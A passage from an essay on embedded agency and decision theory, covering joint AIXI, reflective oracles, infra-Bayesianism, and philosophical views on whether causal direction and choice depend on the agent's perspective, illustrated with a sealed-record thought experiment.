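A prior with more than two hypotheses might do better. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study this question in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* using joint AIXI, an agent with a universal prior over the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of its acts and percepts. Its hypotheses therefore have to predict its acts as well as its percepts. When it considers an act, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the act, which makes it a kind of evidential agent.

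Joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its prior has no grain of truth. Because Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about which actions Joint AIXI will take, they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and the next percept is the same digit. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule for any series of acts, but they prove that the joint prior fails to learn it for at least one series, which no program can produce. However long the copying continues, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match its act. The product of its probabilities for each successive match goes to zero.

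Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next digits can add up to less than one. The agent can repair this by rescaling them to sum to one at every step. Its probability for the correct percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

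The negative result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that joint AIXI would fail in practice. Joint AIXI picks actions to earn reward, rather than to defeat the forecasts as an adversary would, so it may never produce a series on which the forecasts fail. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it does.

They also mention another mixture, which updates the weights only by how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts given the acts. The hypotheses may still contain evidential connections between acts and percepts, but a hypothesis gains no weight from predicting the agent's acts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every history of percepts at least as much probability as ordinary AIXI's mixture does, so it avoids the failure in the copying environment. In the repeated sealed-record example, both ways of updating give the same weights, because tracking and coin predict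 the agent's acts equally well.

### Adding a grain of uncertainty

Meulemans and colleagues also use hypotheses that cover both acts and percepts. They call each hypothesis a universe because it describes the agent and its environment as one process. Their embedded Bayesian agent updates on both its acts and its percepts, and ranks acts evidentially. They chose the evidential rule partly because it lets similar agents cooperate, and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

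To avoid acts with probability zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a grain of uncertainty, which means that the agent's mixture gives positive probability to every finite history followed by any act. The agent can meet this requirement by including just one universe in which all acts and percepts are random. In the repeated example, the coin hypothesis serves this purpose.

A grain of uncertainty gives every act a value, but that value may be wrong. We can show this by adding a third hypothesis to the repeated example and giving all three equal initial weight. Under the third hypothesis, U is independent of the act, and the agent does whatever EDT recommends given the prior over all three hypotheses.

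The new hypothesis refers to itself, so we have to work out which act it predicts. In the first round, it must predict A = 1. If it does, A = 1 is worth $6 and A = 0 is worth $4, so EDT recommends A = 1, as predicted. If it predicted A = 0, A = 1 would be worth $7 and A = 0 would be worth $5, so EDT would still recommend A = 1 and the prediction would be wrong. In every later round, apart from exact ties, the same check leaves exactly one consistent act.

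The prior now has a grain of truth, and the agent gradually becomes certain of what it will do. But the $4 value for A = 0 comes only from tracking and coin, which are both false, because the true hypothesis gives A = 0 a probability of zero in that round. Once the agent has settled on A = 0, its value for A = 1 comes from the same two false hypotheses. The convergence theorem covers only histories that can occur, so the forecasts that the grain of uncertainty provides for the other acts need not be accurate.

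Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent's choice as if it were deciding which universe to live in. If all the universes are deterministic, conditioning on an act removes those in which the agent does something else. The agent picks the act for which the remaining universes are best. If its prior has a grain of truth, its forecasts converge to those of the actual universe, which already contained that choice. But this convergence does not show whether the universes the agent rejected would have been worse.

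They also prove that the evidential rule makes no difference when the agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment. In that case, an agent that plans as far ahead as possible behaves exactly like one that treats its acts as outside inputs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the two sets of beliefs should usually be connected. Describing two copies of the same agent takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated agents, so a prior that favors simple worlds will favor worlds in which other agents resemble this one.

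Their main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An evidential agent that knows it faces a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Repeated play would confirm this connection between the players, whereas the connection between A and U fades because the agent sees mismatches.

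An agent that keeps cooperating cannot learn from repeated play whether it faces a copy of itself or a player who always cooperates. Suppose it gives probability p to facing a copy and 1 − p to facing a player who always cooperates, and its own act does not change these probabilities. Cooperating is worth 2, and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so the agent cooperates if p is above 0.5. From then on, both hypotheses predict that the other player will cooperate too, so the agent may give up a point in every round without ever finding out.

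### Reflective oracles

The self-referring hypothesis was easy to check because there were only two acts. A reflective oracle makes this kind of self-reference possible in general. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Given a program and a number q, a reflective oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than q. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs.

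The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly q. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always giving the same answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that such oracles exist. A program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although it can never determine when they have settled.

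With a reflective oracle, AIXI's hypotheses can include environments that contain other agents like it. The oracle also solves a problem for Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its own policy and another about its environment. It uses the first set to predict its later actions and looks for the best action to take now. The proof that it learns to act like AIXI requires its real policy to be among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies for which this is true, but reflective oracles provide one.

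*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines a reflective oracle with a single prior over acts and percepts. The agent performs the act with the highest expected total reward given its history and that act. It forecasts its later acts instead of planning them, so it can learn that it does not fully control them. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site may enter a room where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly, whereas an agent that forecasts its own acts can learn to stay out.

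Forecasting its own later acts can also make an agent too cautious. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could also choose to drown. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. The agent will jump only if it thinks the probability that it will swim is above 100/110, or about 0.91. If it puts that probability at 0.8, it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. An agent that planned its later acts would jump, but in the radiation example it would also walk back into the radiation.

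The oracle solves the grain-of-truth problem and also keeps probabilities from reaching zero. Wyeth's prior gives some probability to every finite history, even if the agent reads its own source code. Wyeth leaves open what happens to an act's value as its probability approaches zero. If every act always has some fixed chance of happening by accident, the agent's values for all its acts converge to the true ones. This is the tremble again, and it works because the accidents make the agent try every act.

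Wyeth also tried to prove that, in a deterministic environment, an agent that is confident enough in its own future choices will act almost optimally. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue acts it does not normally perform and the proof did not allow for this. The same problem appears in the repeated sealed-record example, so giving the agent an accurate model of itself has not removed it.

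These agents are also far from anything that could exist. A reflective oracle lets agents with equal and unlimited computing power reason about one another, but it doesn't help an agent that is too small to model its world.

### Does leaving out the truth protect choice?

Non-realizability has one advantage for an agent that has to choose: if its real behavior is not among its hypotheses, learning need not make it certain of what it will do. In the repeated example, the probability of A = 1 stays at 0.5 forever, so EDT can always compare the two acts. Ordinary AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own acts at all. Wyeth remarks that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction, as Levi thought it should.

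An agent's prior can reasonably leave out whatever causes its acts when those acts affect the world only through their consequences. The convergence theorem still applies as long as the prior includes the environment. Leaving out the causes makes for a bad model when they matter in other ways, as they do for the robot in the radioactive room or for two copies of the same agent.

If the prior also leaves out the true environment, the agent loses the guarantee even for the acts it performs. This is a serious loss for EDT, which depends entirely on conditional forecasts. The agent in the repeated example did not need the guarantee, because one of its hypotheses happened to describe the record correctly. With only the tracking hypothesis, it would have expected $9 from A = 1 forever while earning $5.

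The agent also makes a mistake about itself. It thinks its act is a coin toss, so it keeps considering A = 1. Such a mistake can keep an alternative available for comparison, but it gives the agent no reason to trust the result. To have good reason to trust it, the agent needs to be right about how the world would respond to A = 1.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is designed to leave the agent's options open without assigning them made-up probabilities. It represents a belief as a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. (The formal version also allows the probabilities to sum to less than one.) The agent can therefore represent the kind of Knightian uncertainty that Aaronson discusses.

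For example, suppose the agent facing the sealed record believes only that the probability of U = 1 is at least 0.3, whichever act it performs. In the worst case, A = 1 is worth $3 and A = 0 is worth $4, so the agent performs A = 0. These minimum values hold if the true distribution is in the set. This condition is much easier to satisfy than a grain of truth for one precise hypothesis, because the agent can describe the part of the world it understands and leave the rest open.

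Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, apply this idea to agents that are part of the physical world. Their hypotheses cover both physical states and the outputs of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then identifies, roughly, which computations the physical world is running. The world counts as running a computation if a different output would have required a different physical state. In the sealed-record example, the act register depends on the output of the agent's decision program and the record does not, so only the act register is a physical trace of the program.

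The test requires real uncertainty about the output, because if a hypothesis already made the output certain, there would be no other output to compare. With an ordinary Bayesian prior, the bridge transform would count almost every program as running.

The agent must also be uncertain about its own policy. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent with a memory tape inside a quantum system. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, which the article describes as representing "free will". For each policy, quantum mechanics gives the probability of every possible measurement on the agent and its environment. The agent can therefore evaluate a policy it will never follow without treating its own action as a chance event.

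But in the quantum model, the forecasts for different policies come from rules the modeler supplies, one for each policy, that describe how the combined system changes over time. Changing the policy therefore changes the law for the part of the world that contains the agent. CDT made a similar change when it replaced the step that sets A. Infra-Bayesian physicalism changes the agent's program instead of a single act, which also affects any copies of the program, but it still assumes what would happen if the agent chose differently.

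An agent that judges by the worst case may see no point in trying if its set includes distributions in which its efforts almost always fail. The framework also doesn't allow running an extra computation to count as bad in itself, although someone might reasonably want a simulation of suffering not to run. The quantum article describes the framework as tentative, and its results cover only a simplified agent with a finite memory and a fixed time limit.

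## Is the agent's own standpoint privileged?

An agent can keep its options open by leaving the causes of its acts out of its model, but a bystander modeling the same agent has no reason to leave them out. If the two disagree, the agent might claim that its standpoint is privileged. The claim could mean that the agent has special information, such as knowledge of its own intentions. It could mean that the agent may treat its own acts differently from other events, as CDT does with do(a). Or it could mean that the agent has special authority over macroscopic facts, so that what a record shows would depend on that agent's prior.

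Agents have special information only in the way a card player does after looking at their own hand. In the sealed-record example, the agent may notice an urge that nobody else can see. But someone who has read the record knows more about U than the agent, and a brain scan might reveal an urge the agent has missed. It is harder to say whether an agent that treats its own acts specially is also claiming special authority.

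### Two observers and one record

Suppose the agent has just performed A = 1 and the record is still sealed. A bystander who shares the agent's original prior sees the act, conditions on it, and gives R = 1 a probability of 0.9. The agent also knows that it performed A = 1, but it treats its act as an intervention and never updates on it, so its probability for R = 1 stays at 0.5.

The content of the record is a macroscopic fact, and the agent and the bystander would bet against each other on it. The agent values a ticket that pays $1 if R = 1 at 50 cents, so it would sell the ticket for 60 cents. The bystander values the ticket at 90 cents and would buy it at that price. If U influences the act as the prior describes, the agent loses 30 cents on average. After A = 0, the bystander's probability that R = 1 is 0.1 and the agent's is still 0.5, so the agent would buy the ticket for 40 cents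 and again lose 30 cents on average.

Such a disagreement is consistent with a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose that two people start with the same prior, and that each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If both have conditioned on everything they know, their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. The agent and the bystander have the same prior and can tell each other their probabilities, but the agent has not conditioned on A = 1, so the theorem does not apply. We could instead say that the agent did condition on A = 1, but started from a different prior in which A and U are independent. The theorem still does not apply, because the agent and the bystander then have different priors.

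An agent that follows ordinary CDT avoids the problem. It uses do(A=1) and do(A=0) only to compare its acts, and these calculations leave its beliefs unchanged. After performing A = 1, it conditions on the act as it would on any other observation, so its probability of U = 1 becomes 0.9, the same as the bystander's. It can still hold that A = 0 would have paid a dollar more. Its probability may move toward 0.9 before it acts, as it becomes confident that it will perform A = 1. This doesn't affect how it ranks the acts, because CDT uses the same probability of U = 1 for both.

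### Interventions as the mark of the self

Some authors use interventions for more than ranking acts. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, argues that ordinary Bayesian probability describes someone who only observes, and needs interventions to describe someone who also acts. On this view, an agent marks events as its own by treating them as interventions. Ortega compares this to the immune system, which must continually distinguish the body from everything else. Without this marking, he thinks, a person would experience life as a "film with no recognizable protagonist".

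His main example has two urns. The left one contains one white ball and three black ones, and the right one contains three white balls and one black. First, the world either swaps the urns or leaves them alone, with equal probability, and the agent does not see which. Next, the agent keeps one urn. Finally, the world draws a ball from it. The rule for the agent's choice is to keep the left urn with probability 3/4 if the urns are in their original places, and with probability 1/4 if they are not. If the agent conditions on having kept the left urn, it gets

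P(swapped | left) = (1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 1/4.

The agent would then have learned about the swap from its own choice, which Ortega says violates common sense. It could not have followed the rule, because it did not know whether the urns had been swapped. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it gives "left" a probability of 1 whether or not they were swapped, and the probability of a swap stays at 1/2. If the ball then turns out to be black, the probability of a swap falls to 1/4. Ortega concludes that an agent can never learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

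The urns support a weaker conclusion. The agent chose without knowing about the swap, so its choice was independent of the swap, and a bystander who knew this would also give the swap a probability of 1/2. The rule was a wrong description of how the agent chose. In the sealed-record example, U does influence the act, and an agent that took Ortega's advice would sell tickets to the bystander for 60 cents. In Ortega's account, treating a choice as an intervention means declaring that it followed entirely from what the agent knew at the time. This is true of an agent with integrity in Huttegger's sense, whose beliefs, desires and decision rule fully determine its act, but an agent doesn't gain integrity by making the declaration.

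When an act is independent of the hidden state, marking it does have a benefit. In another of Ortega's examples, a visitor from another planet doesn't know whether the weather controls the barometer or the reverse, and considers both equally likely. A low reading goes with sunshine three times out of four. If the visitor merely sees a low reading and then rain, the two hypotheses remain equally likely, because they give the same probabilities to everything the visitor can observe without interfering. But if the visitor sets the barometer low by hand and then sees rain, the probability that the weather is in control rises to 2/3, because rain had a probability of 1/2 if the weather is in control and 1/4 if the barometer is.

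The visitor learned about causes by acting, but anyone who watched the visitor set the barometer could draw the same conclusion. The inference relies on the setting being independent of the weather, regardless of who made it. Ortega leaves open how an agent decides which events to mark as its own, and whether it has to learn this. An embedded agent needs an answer because something like U may move its hand without the agent noticing.

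### Does causal direction depend on the observer?

The agent and the bystander can settle their bet by opening the record, but a disagreement about which of two events caused the other may be harder to settle. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price compared causation to color. They argued that the human ability to intervene helps determine which events count as causes, much as human eyes help determine which things count as red.

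Price (2005) argues in *Causal Perspectivalism* that causal concepts depend on the deliberating agent's situation, and that creatures in different circumstances would apply the same concepts differently. People know a lot about the past and much less about the future, so when they deliberate they hold the past fixed and ask what would follow. Ismael's *How Do Causes Depend on Us* (2015) quotes Price's question of whether "cause" and "effect" are like "us" and "them", words that people apply according to where they stand.

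The philosopher James Woodward objected that Menzies and Price's view makes causation too subjective. He holds that once someone has chosen the variables and the level of detail, the causal relations between the variables are objective. Price (2014) replies in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that the two views are closer than Woodward believes.

The sealed-record example provides a test of Pearl's view that causal direction comes from the boundary of a model. A modeler who treats U as set from outside can write the copying step as R = U, and one who treats R as set from outside can write U = R. Both equations are true in all 20 microstates. But changing U before the copying would have changed R, whereas flipping R after the copying leaves U as it was. U = R holds only because the register started blank, and a state with a flipped register does not trace back to a blank start. Pearl is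 right that the modeler chooses which equation to write, but the blank start explains why only R = U is useful to someone who wants to change things. Ismael makes the same point about the low-entropy beginning of the universe.

The boundary also explains why the two observers disagree. A deliberating agent puts its own decision outside the model, so nothing in the model causes A. The bystander puts the agent inside, where A depends on U. The agent's boundary is suitable for comparing acts, but once the agent has performed A = 1 and wants to know what the record shows, it needs the dependence of A on U, which its model leaves out.

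In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) ask what kind of physical system could have a causal perspective. Their minimal agent has a power source, sensors, actuators and a learning machine. The actuators do work on the world, and the world does work on the sensors. Whenever the agent acts, a copy of the command goes to an emulator, which predicts the next sensor reading. The agent compares this prediction with the actual reading and uses the difference to improve the emulator.

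Each of these parts gives off energy to its surroundings, usually as heat. A sensor has to return to its resting state before it can register anything new, and this reset is irreversible. The learning machine makes its outputs more orderly as it learns, and adds at least as much disorder to its surroundings. In classical physics it also needs thermal noise, since cooling it to remove the noise slows learning. The agent can therefore run only in the direction of increasing entropy, so it acts on the future and senses the past.

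Agents with the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learning machine share a perspective and should arrive at similar causal models. Evans and colleagues regard this agreement as a form of objectivity. If entropy increased in opposite directions in time in two regions of the universe, agents in the two regions would disagree about which events are causes. Evans and colleagues consider this a feature of their account. Such agents could still agree on what R showed at each moment and at which end of the process both registers were blank. They would disagree only about which end to call the beginning. So even if causal direction depends on perspective, no agent has special authority about what the record shows.

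Agents who share a perspective can also agree on a wrong causal model. Suppose many copies of the minimal agent play the sealed-record game, and U influences their acts. Each copy finds that the record matches its command 90 percent of the time. If it learns only how its sensor readings vary with its commands, it will conclude that performing A = 1 makes the record show 1, and the other copies will agree. They could discover their mistake by choosing their acts by coin toss, because the record would then match only half the time. As with the barometer, a bystander could learn the same thing from these trials.

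### Why agents use macroscopic variables

Observers with very different sensors might not divide the world into the same macrostates. Ismael accepts that if we could divide it any way we liked, we could find macrostates under which the usual arrow of time runs backward. For example, one could follow all the microstates in an ordinary macrostate for a hundred years and then reverse the motion of every particle. The resulting set has the same volume as the original macrostate but is spread through the space of microstates in extremely fine threads. But Ismael thinks we should consider only perspectives that agents inside the world could have, with physical sensors and actuators.

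This changes the question from which divisions are possible to which ones an agent could use. Ismael compares agents to the turbines in a hydroelectric dam. The physics of a turbine explains why it turns with the current, but turbines exist because people wanted to exploit the current. Similarly, she argues, agents that gather information exist because the growth of entropy gives them something to exploit. A hole in the ground is useful to a fox because it is a record, and a fox that knows the hole probably means a rodent nearby does better than one that doesn't.

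Microscopic information would usually add little. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in a tree could not use that knowledge to predict the tree's behavior without also knowing about every air molecule and stray neutron that would hit it. In ordinary conditions, a system's macrostate already contains nearly everything from its past that helps predict its macroscopic future. Gathering microscopic detail also takes energy.

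Ismael supports this with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's model of when an organism should respond to a cue. His example is sea moss, which can grow spikes all the time or only when it detects a chemical from sea slugs. Suppose slugs are present 10 percent of the time, and growing spikes gains the moss 8 units when slugs are present and loses it 1 unit when they are absent. Compared with always doing the right thing, moss that never grows spikes loses 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 units on average, and moss that always grows them loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units. Moss that follows a cue with a 5 percent error rate loses only 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.085 units. A microscopic sensor that lowered the error rate to 4 percent would save another 0.017 units, so it would be worth having only if the moss lost less than that by having it.

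On Ismael's view, which she calls "thoughtful perspectivalism", agents see the world in macroscopic terms, but the patterns they see are real. Her argument gives a good reason why agents that evolved separately would settle on similar variables, as they must to share a public world. But the argument applies only to typical conditions. In the sealed-record example, N is microscopic but can be very useful, because anyone who knows both N and A can work out U with certainty. An observer who could measure N would win bets against both the agent and the bystander, but all three would be betting on the same record.

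### Where the alternatives come from

An agent that shares a public world with other observers also needs alternatives to choose between, only one of which happens. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, traces these alternatives to what a description leaves out. A person pushing a piston and wind pushing air down a mountainside both heat a gas by compressing it, and either can count as an agent if we ignore what made it move. Rovelli calls a person deciding whether to open a door an independent agent because the person's internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Several macroscopic futures are then compatible with the same macroscopic past, even if every microstate has exactly one future.

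The laws of motion don't explain why the branches lie in the future, so Rovelli explains it with entropy. In his model, the agent is a warm body that occasionally touches a cooler world made of N parts. At each contact, heat usually flows from the body into one of the parts, which stays warmer than the others for a while. This selects one of N alternatives and so produces log₂ N bits of information, which have to come from an increase in entropy. The body cannot select anything if it is only as warm as the world. To select between two alternatives, it needs excess thermal energy well above k_B T, where T is the temperature of the world. At room temperature, k_B T is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

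The model shows how growing entropy can put the effects of such a selection in the future. But the warm body doesn't compare anything, so it has no choice even in the modest sense. A chess computer does compare moves, but Rovelli says its choice produces no entropy because its rules and macroscopic state already settle the move. His independent agency is therefore closer to unpredictability than to choice. It also depends on who is describing the agent. A bystander who knew U and N could predict the act and would no longer count the agent as independent, although the agent itself would not have changed.

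Price (2024), in *The Practical arrow*, asks whether an observer that represents itself must also be an agent. He recalls his earlier claim with Menzies that people have access to the world both as observers and as agents who can intervene in it. This distinction matters for a fully Bayesian agent because a prior that covers its own movements makes it only an observer of itself. It could predict its next step the way it predicts the weather. To be an agent in the modest sense, it also has to choose by comparing acts.

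Jessica Taylor, who helped prove that reflective oracles exist, takes the agent's point of view as basic. She starts with an agent that can observe and act, and explains causes and physical laws in terms of what such an agent could test. For example, the agent can test "If I strike this match, it will light" by striking the match. But "I will take action A" cannot be a law for the agent, because the agent could refute it by doing something else.

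Determinism then becomes the hypothesis that the agent runs on a particular computer, and the agent could refute it by finding that its acts differed from the computer's outputs. Suppose it tries to make them differ by simulating the computer up to time t and then doing the opposite of what the computer does at t. If the agent runs on that computer, the simulation can't finish before t, so the result comes too late. A faster computer could send the agent a prediction in time, but the message would be one of the agent's inputs, so the faster computer would have to compute how the agent would respond before selecting a message. Taylor concludes that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what the agent can know.

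Taylor's account puts the agent first in the order of explanation, but doesn't give the agent authority over the facts, since the match may fail to light whatever the agent believes. Her starting assumption, that the agent could have acted differently, is less secure, because determinism seems to deny it and an agent that predicts "I will take action A" may be right every time. She also describes the view so far as nearly solipsistic, because it covers only one agent and leaves defining other agents for later. Until it includes them, it can't explain why the agent should care that a bystander gives the record a probability of 0.9.

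Ebtekar, partly in work with Hutter, takes an agent's options to represent other agents, rivals that respond to the same situation with different algorithms. Evolution might begin with simple algorithms such as "always do A" and "always do B", and favor whichever leaves more descendants. In a complicated environment, no organism could store the best response to every situation. A more successful algorithm would have the organism imagine being an agent that does A, then one that does B, and do whichever has the better result. The agent can't change which algorithm it follows, and the rejected act never happens. But the comparison still determines what it does, so this is choice in the modest sense.

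The sealed-record example shows what selection would favor. Suppose individuals in three lineages leave descendants in proportion to their payoffs. Members of the first always perform A = 1 and earn $5 on average, and members of the second always perform A = 0 and earn $6. In the third, the act follows U 90 percent of the time, and the average is $5.50. Members of this third lineage that perform A = 1 earn $9 on average, while those that perform A = 0 earn only $2. But their descendants inherit the rule rather than the act, so the lineage that always performs A = 0 still grows fastest. If it starts out the same size as the lineage that always performs A = 1, it will be about six times as large after ten generations. Selection here favors the act that CDT recommends, and a bystander could count the lineages as easily as a member could.

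Ebtekar concedes that selection may work against CDT in settings like Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor can recognize which lineage an individual belongs to and is almost always right. A lineage that takes one box then earns far more on average than a lineage that takes both. An agent that imagined being each kind of agent would also take one box, as long as it also imagined how the predictor treats each kind. Ebtekar's procedure seems closer to functional decision theory than to CDT, because the agent considers what would follow from having a different algorithm.

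Natural selection can explain why there are agents that compare options, but it does not show that they choose well by their own standards. It favors whatever leaves the most descendants, and an agent may care about something else. Ebtekar would like to base a theory of rational agency on an idealized version of what selection favors, but asks whether this could still define rationality for an agent too powerful to face selection.
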